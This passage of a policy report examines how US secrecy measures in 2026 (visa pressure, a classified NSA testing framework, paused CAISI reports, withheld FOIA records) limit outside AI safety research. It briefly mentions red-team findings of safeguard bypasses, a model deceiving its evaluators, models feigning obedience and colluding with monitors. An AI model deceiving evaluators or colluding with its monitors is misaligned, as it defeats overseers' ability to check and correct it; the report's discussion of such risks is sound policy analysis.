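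The number of people graded vetting would exclude depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. To exclude as many as the export rule, they would have to reject 26 of the 36 remaining researchers in sensitive jobs, or about 72%. By rejecting that many, the government would effectively be deciding that it didn't trust the laboratory's safety team, whatever its members' nationality.

### Visas as a source of pressure

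Officials could also pressure foreign researchers through their visas, without restricting any model. In a filing for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The filing doesn't show that the government has taken any such action (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*).

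The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, the main visa for specialized foreign workers, at Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. Some may since have left or become permanent residents, but the figure suggests that action against the company's visas could affect many people.

A visa holder also has less freedom to dissent than a colleague with a green card. An H-1B worker who loses her job currently has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her status or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. Any researcher who resigned over an unsafe model would lose her salary, but a visa holder might also have to leave the country. Managers worried about retaliation might also ask visa holders to avoid public criticism for their own protection, and the public would then hear less from people who knew the model well.

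Permanent residency would give her more security and, under the export rule, let her keep her access. Getting it often depends on her employer too. Rahman reports that the administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a certification program that many workers must go through to get an employment-based green card. A similar suspension of an AI company could leave its researchers in the category that the June order excluded.

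China has also restricted its own experts' travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. In March 2025, *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not travel abroad freely. Such limits make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to meet their American counterparts. Although the reports concern people working in China, the limits may also discourage a Chinese researcher from taking a job in California if she fears that she couldn't return to it after visiting her family.

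## Confidential government testing of frontier models

The export order against Anthropic was short-lived, but another policy from June 2026 was still in force that November and may matter more to outside researchers. The US government set up a program to test the most capable models and refused to publish the program's rules, while the government's main testing office stopped releasing reports. Academics and civil-society groups never had much access to unreleased models, but they had previously been able to read some of what the government learned about them.

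### What the June order set up

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Under the published text, the NSA and other agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. Partners may receive the model well before the public launch, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

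Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory license. But ten days later the government showed that it could take Fable 5 off the market with a letter, which gave companies a reason to cooperate.

The testing provisions mention researchers only once, in directing agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody a right to see one. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against outside threats. A model that deceives its evaluators might therefore go through the whole review without being tested for deception, leaving both the government and outsiders without that evidence.

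The agencies had 60 days to design the detailed rules, known as the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on 4 August. Researchers and allied governments outside the process would have to guess how it worked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

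Some of the contents leaked that day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the models would be kept in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses them, and "employees" would have limited access. Axios doesn't specify whose employees. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, its safety researchers could lose weeks of testing shortly before a launch.

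### What companies can say about the results

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". So a company can announce that it took part, but it isn't publicly known whether the framework's nondisclosure terms would let it describe what officials found.

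A company can still publish its own tests, but a score on the classified benchmark would probably be classified too, because the government would have produced it. OpenAI's cleared staff might know that score but be unable to mention it in a safety report or correct an uncleared colleague who had drawn the wrong conclusion.

Before 2026, outsiders already depended heavily on what companies chose to reveal. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with NIST, the government's standards agency, didn't provide for public reports. OpenAI nevertheless described some of the testing on its blog. According to CyberScoop, the work with NIST revealed two new vulnerabilities. Readers learned about them because OpenAI wanted to show that the partnership worked, but a company has less reason to publicize a flaw it can't fix.

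NIST's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also published some of its own research, including *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about a contest in which people attacked AI models and their defenses. CAISI also compared Chinese models with American ones. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) objected that open findings benefit "the entire research ecosystem".

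By November, CAISI had a longer name and no permanent leader, and it had still not resumed publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Some hope this will bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will tone down its findings to suit the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening without seeing the findings.

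OpenAI and others argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency instead of an intelligence agency, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. That would help outsiders only if the agency could publish, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing even though it was a civilian agency.

### The demand to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, led the effort with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have to withhold some details for national security, but asks for the review's standards, requirements, structure and "operational details". The signers included Public Citizen on the left, Americans for Prosperity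 on the right, and the R Street Institute, which opposes any government control of AI.

U.S. senators had already asked for something similar in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which requests an unclassified explanation of how the administration decides to restrict a model, with a classified annex if necessary.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Developers could also train their models on published questions, so a high score would mean very little. A columnist at Semafor argues that the real purpose of the testing is to give the government a head start on new capabilities it could use for attack or defense, and that it would want to keep those private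 anyway. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there may be little for the government to hide.

These are good reasons to withhold the questions and some of the scores, but much weaker reasons to withhold the legal basis for the review or the procedure for choosing which companies get early access. The threshold for a covered model is a harder case. Publishing it would reveal to other countries what the NSA considers dangerous, but without it, outside researchers can't argue that officials set it too high or ignored it. Sandia's engineers, by contrast, could at least show that old bombs failed a numerical limit the Pentagon had accepted.

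The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for documents showing the framework, the companies involved and the legal authority, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Two weeks later it had received 132 pages. Screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that nearly everything useful was blacked out.

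On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of the records it had found in a narrower search, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Officials had to describe each record they withheld, and their list reveals a little:

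| Withheld records | Length | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

Seven pages leave little room for detailed testing standards, though officials may keep those elsewhere. The messages show that the government was clearing named partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The earliest message is dated one day before Anthropic announced that it could give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, so it may concern that decision. In its letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the "serious" damage required for Secret nor the "exceptionally grave"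 damage required for Top Secret. In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

### The unpublished exercise of 2024

The government can also keep safety evidence from the public without classifying it. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 AI researchers attacked AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, citing WIRED, says the researchers found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would give information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu.

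The organizers also wanted to know whether NIST's guidance on AI risk was useful for this kind of test. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague to apply. Anyone using the guidance would have wanted to know this, but NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such work had been very difficult to publish under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of the motive relies on unnamed sources.

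NIST did publish a different study from the same program. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organizations. The program's existence was therefore public, but an outsider looking at NIST's website would have had no obvious sign that a second report existed.

Because Llama's weights are public, another team could repeat that part of the exercise without NIST's permission. If the model had been a secret government system, the 40 researchers would probably have been the only people who could describe the problem, and they could have gone to prison for describing it.

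### A public tool made with nuclear secrets

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is the best example of secrecy helping the public. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from helping people build a nuclear weapon without blocking students who asked about reactors. It couldn't easily write rules for this alone, because much of the knowledge about which details are dangerous is Restricted Data. The NNSA, which had been testing Claude in a classified setting since 2024, drew on what it knew to give Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use outside that setting.

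Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. It tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts and published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%.

The second figure doesn't show that false alarms would be rare in practice. If the test had included 100 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of them would still have had about a 5% chance of making no mistakes, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms once real users were involved, including in conversations about events in the Middle East.

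An outsider can try to get past the classifier by talking to Claude, but she can't check whether the list of warning signs is complete and has to trust the NNSA. That is fairly easy here, since the agency has an obvious interest in preventing nuclear terrorism and no obvious reason to leave a gap. The NSA could do something similar for hacking by telling companies what to block without releasing its benchmark, though its spying would make it harder to trust.

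The method works when officials can turn a secret into instructions that don't reveal it. It probably wouldn't work for questions such as whether a model is pretending to be obedient, because as far as outsiders know, nobody in government has a secret list of reliable signs of that. Researchers would first have to find some.

### What Britain's institute publishes

A state body can test unreleased models and still publish a good deal. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from leading companies before launch, and it has released research papers, reports on general trends and Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart published results for named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A university team can use Inspect on any model it can access and compare its results with the institute's.

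The institute also withholds a lot. Its stated policy is to keep details of its methods confidential so that developers can't tailor their models to the tests, and to publish only selected results, leaving out company secrets and information that bears on national security. In May 2024, for example, it reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to simple attempts to bypass their safeguards, but it identified them only by color, so readers couldn't tell which companies to press about the problem.

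Money explains part of the difference between the two countries. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. But a larger budget would not stop officials from pausing publication. The main reasons Britain's institute publishes more are that its government wants it to and companies keep cooperating.

That cooperation also depends on the US government. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October 2026, according to a *Telegraph* account cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The reversal restored a source of evidence for outsiders in every country. If the US government classified the models, it would have to decide whether to share them with Britain as intelligence. If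 it shared them, Britain would have to follow American rules about what it could publish.

### Other ways for outsiders to see in

Open-weight models are the easiest route because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. There was still a clear gap in September 2026, when Xiaomi put its latest open model at about 46 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, while the leading closed model scored 58. The index measures capability, not whether the two models would fail in the same ways.

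Classifying the leading American laboratories' work wouldn't remove open models that people had already downloaded, and Chinese companies would probably keep releasing new ones. The government could discourage American companies from releasing more. Even if it didn't, outsiders would no longer know how far the open models were behind the frontier, because they couldn't test the classified ones. They might spend a year studying a kind of failure that the newest systems no longer had.

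Outside evaluators working within the companies would see much more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such "embedded" evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit independent evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, and that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the accord. An embedded evaluator would be most useful if her contract let her publish her conclusions and barred the company from dismissing her over them.

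Full classification would force these arrangements to change. Each evaluator would need a clearance, which would generally rule out foreigners. Those who got one would become cleared outsiders, people who can see the project's secrets without working for it. They could go on testing, but the government could stop them from publishing.

A panel of outsiders with security clearances would suit a secret project best. It could resemble the Skipjack review or draw on the expert reserve planned in Trump's June memorandum. The public would get an assessment from people it might have some reason to trust. Congress could make the panel less dependent on officials by appointing some of its members and requiring an unclassified summary of every report, including dissents.

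Theoretical research needs the least access. Someone studying how a weaker monitor could supervise a more capable system can prove a result and publish it without using a frontier model. The exemption for basic research would probably cover much of this work. Even if Congress extended the "born secret" approach to AI, the law would be difficult to enforce against work that needs only a laptop.

### Would outsiders be shut out entirely?

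The answer depends on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | What outsiders could still do | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test open models and older commercial ones; design new tests | Any check on claims about the secret model |
| Interpretability | Develop methods on open models | Knowledge of whether the methods work on the newest system |
| Theory | Nearly everything | Examples of how the most capable models really fail |
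| Policy | Propose laws, sue for records, advise Congress | Many of the facts they need to judge a policy |

Evaluators outside the project could do almost no evaluation of its model, the one that matters most. Their main job is to judge particular systems, and they can't judge a system without using it. They could still write a test and give it to the project, but they might never learn whether anyone had run it. Older commercial models would become less useful as substitutes with each new generation.

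Classification would do little to change the daily work of interpretability researchers outside the project. They need access to a model's weights, which closed laboratories rarely give to outsiders even now, so many academics already work on open models. The harm would come later, when a method that worked well on an open model failed on a much larger secret one. Insiders could fix the method if they noticed, but its inventors wouldn't know it had failed and would keep recommending it to everyone else.

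The claim is weakest for theory. A state project would have good reason to read outside papers, since they are free and reading them reveals none of its secrets. But theorists rely on experiments to learn which assumptions are realistic. If insiders discovered that models were colluding with their monitors, outside theorists might spend years proving results that assume no collusion.

Policy work would continue, but with poorer evidence. The atomic scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945–46 had worked on the bomb, but most AI policy researchers would not have worked on a classified model. They could still argue about who should supervise the project, what it should have to report and who should be able to stop it. The coalition that wrote to Trump in September did this without seeing the framework.

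Congress could also decide in advance which evidence must stay public. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favor public disclosure but would send especially sensitive information only to the government. The proposed FRONTIER Act, which they describe, would divide the evidence in a similar way. Developers would publish a document covering how they review risks before using a new model internally, and would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. If the government took over a developer, duties written for private companies might no longer apply, so Congress would need to impose them on the state project too.
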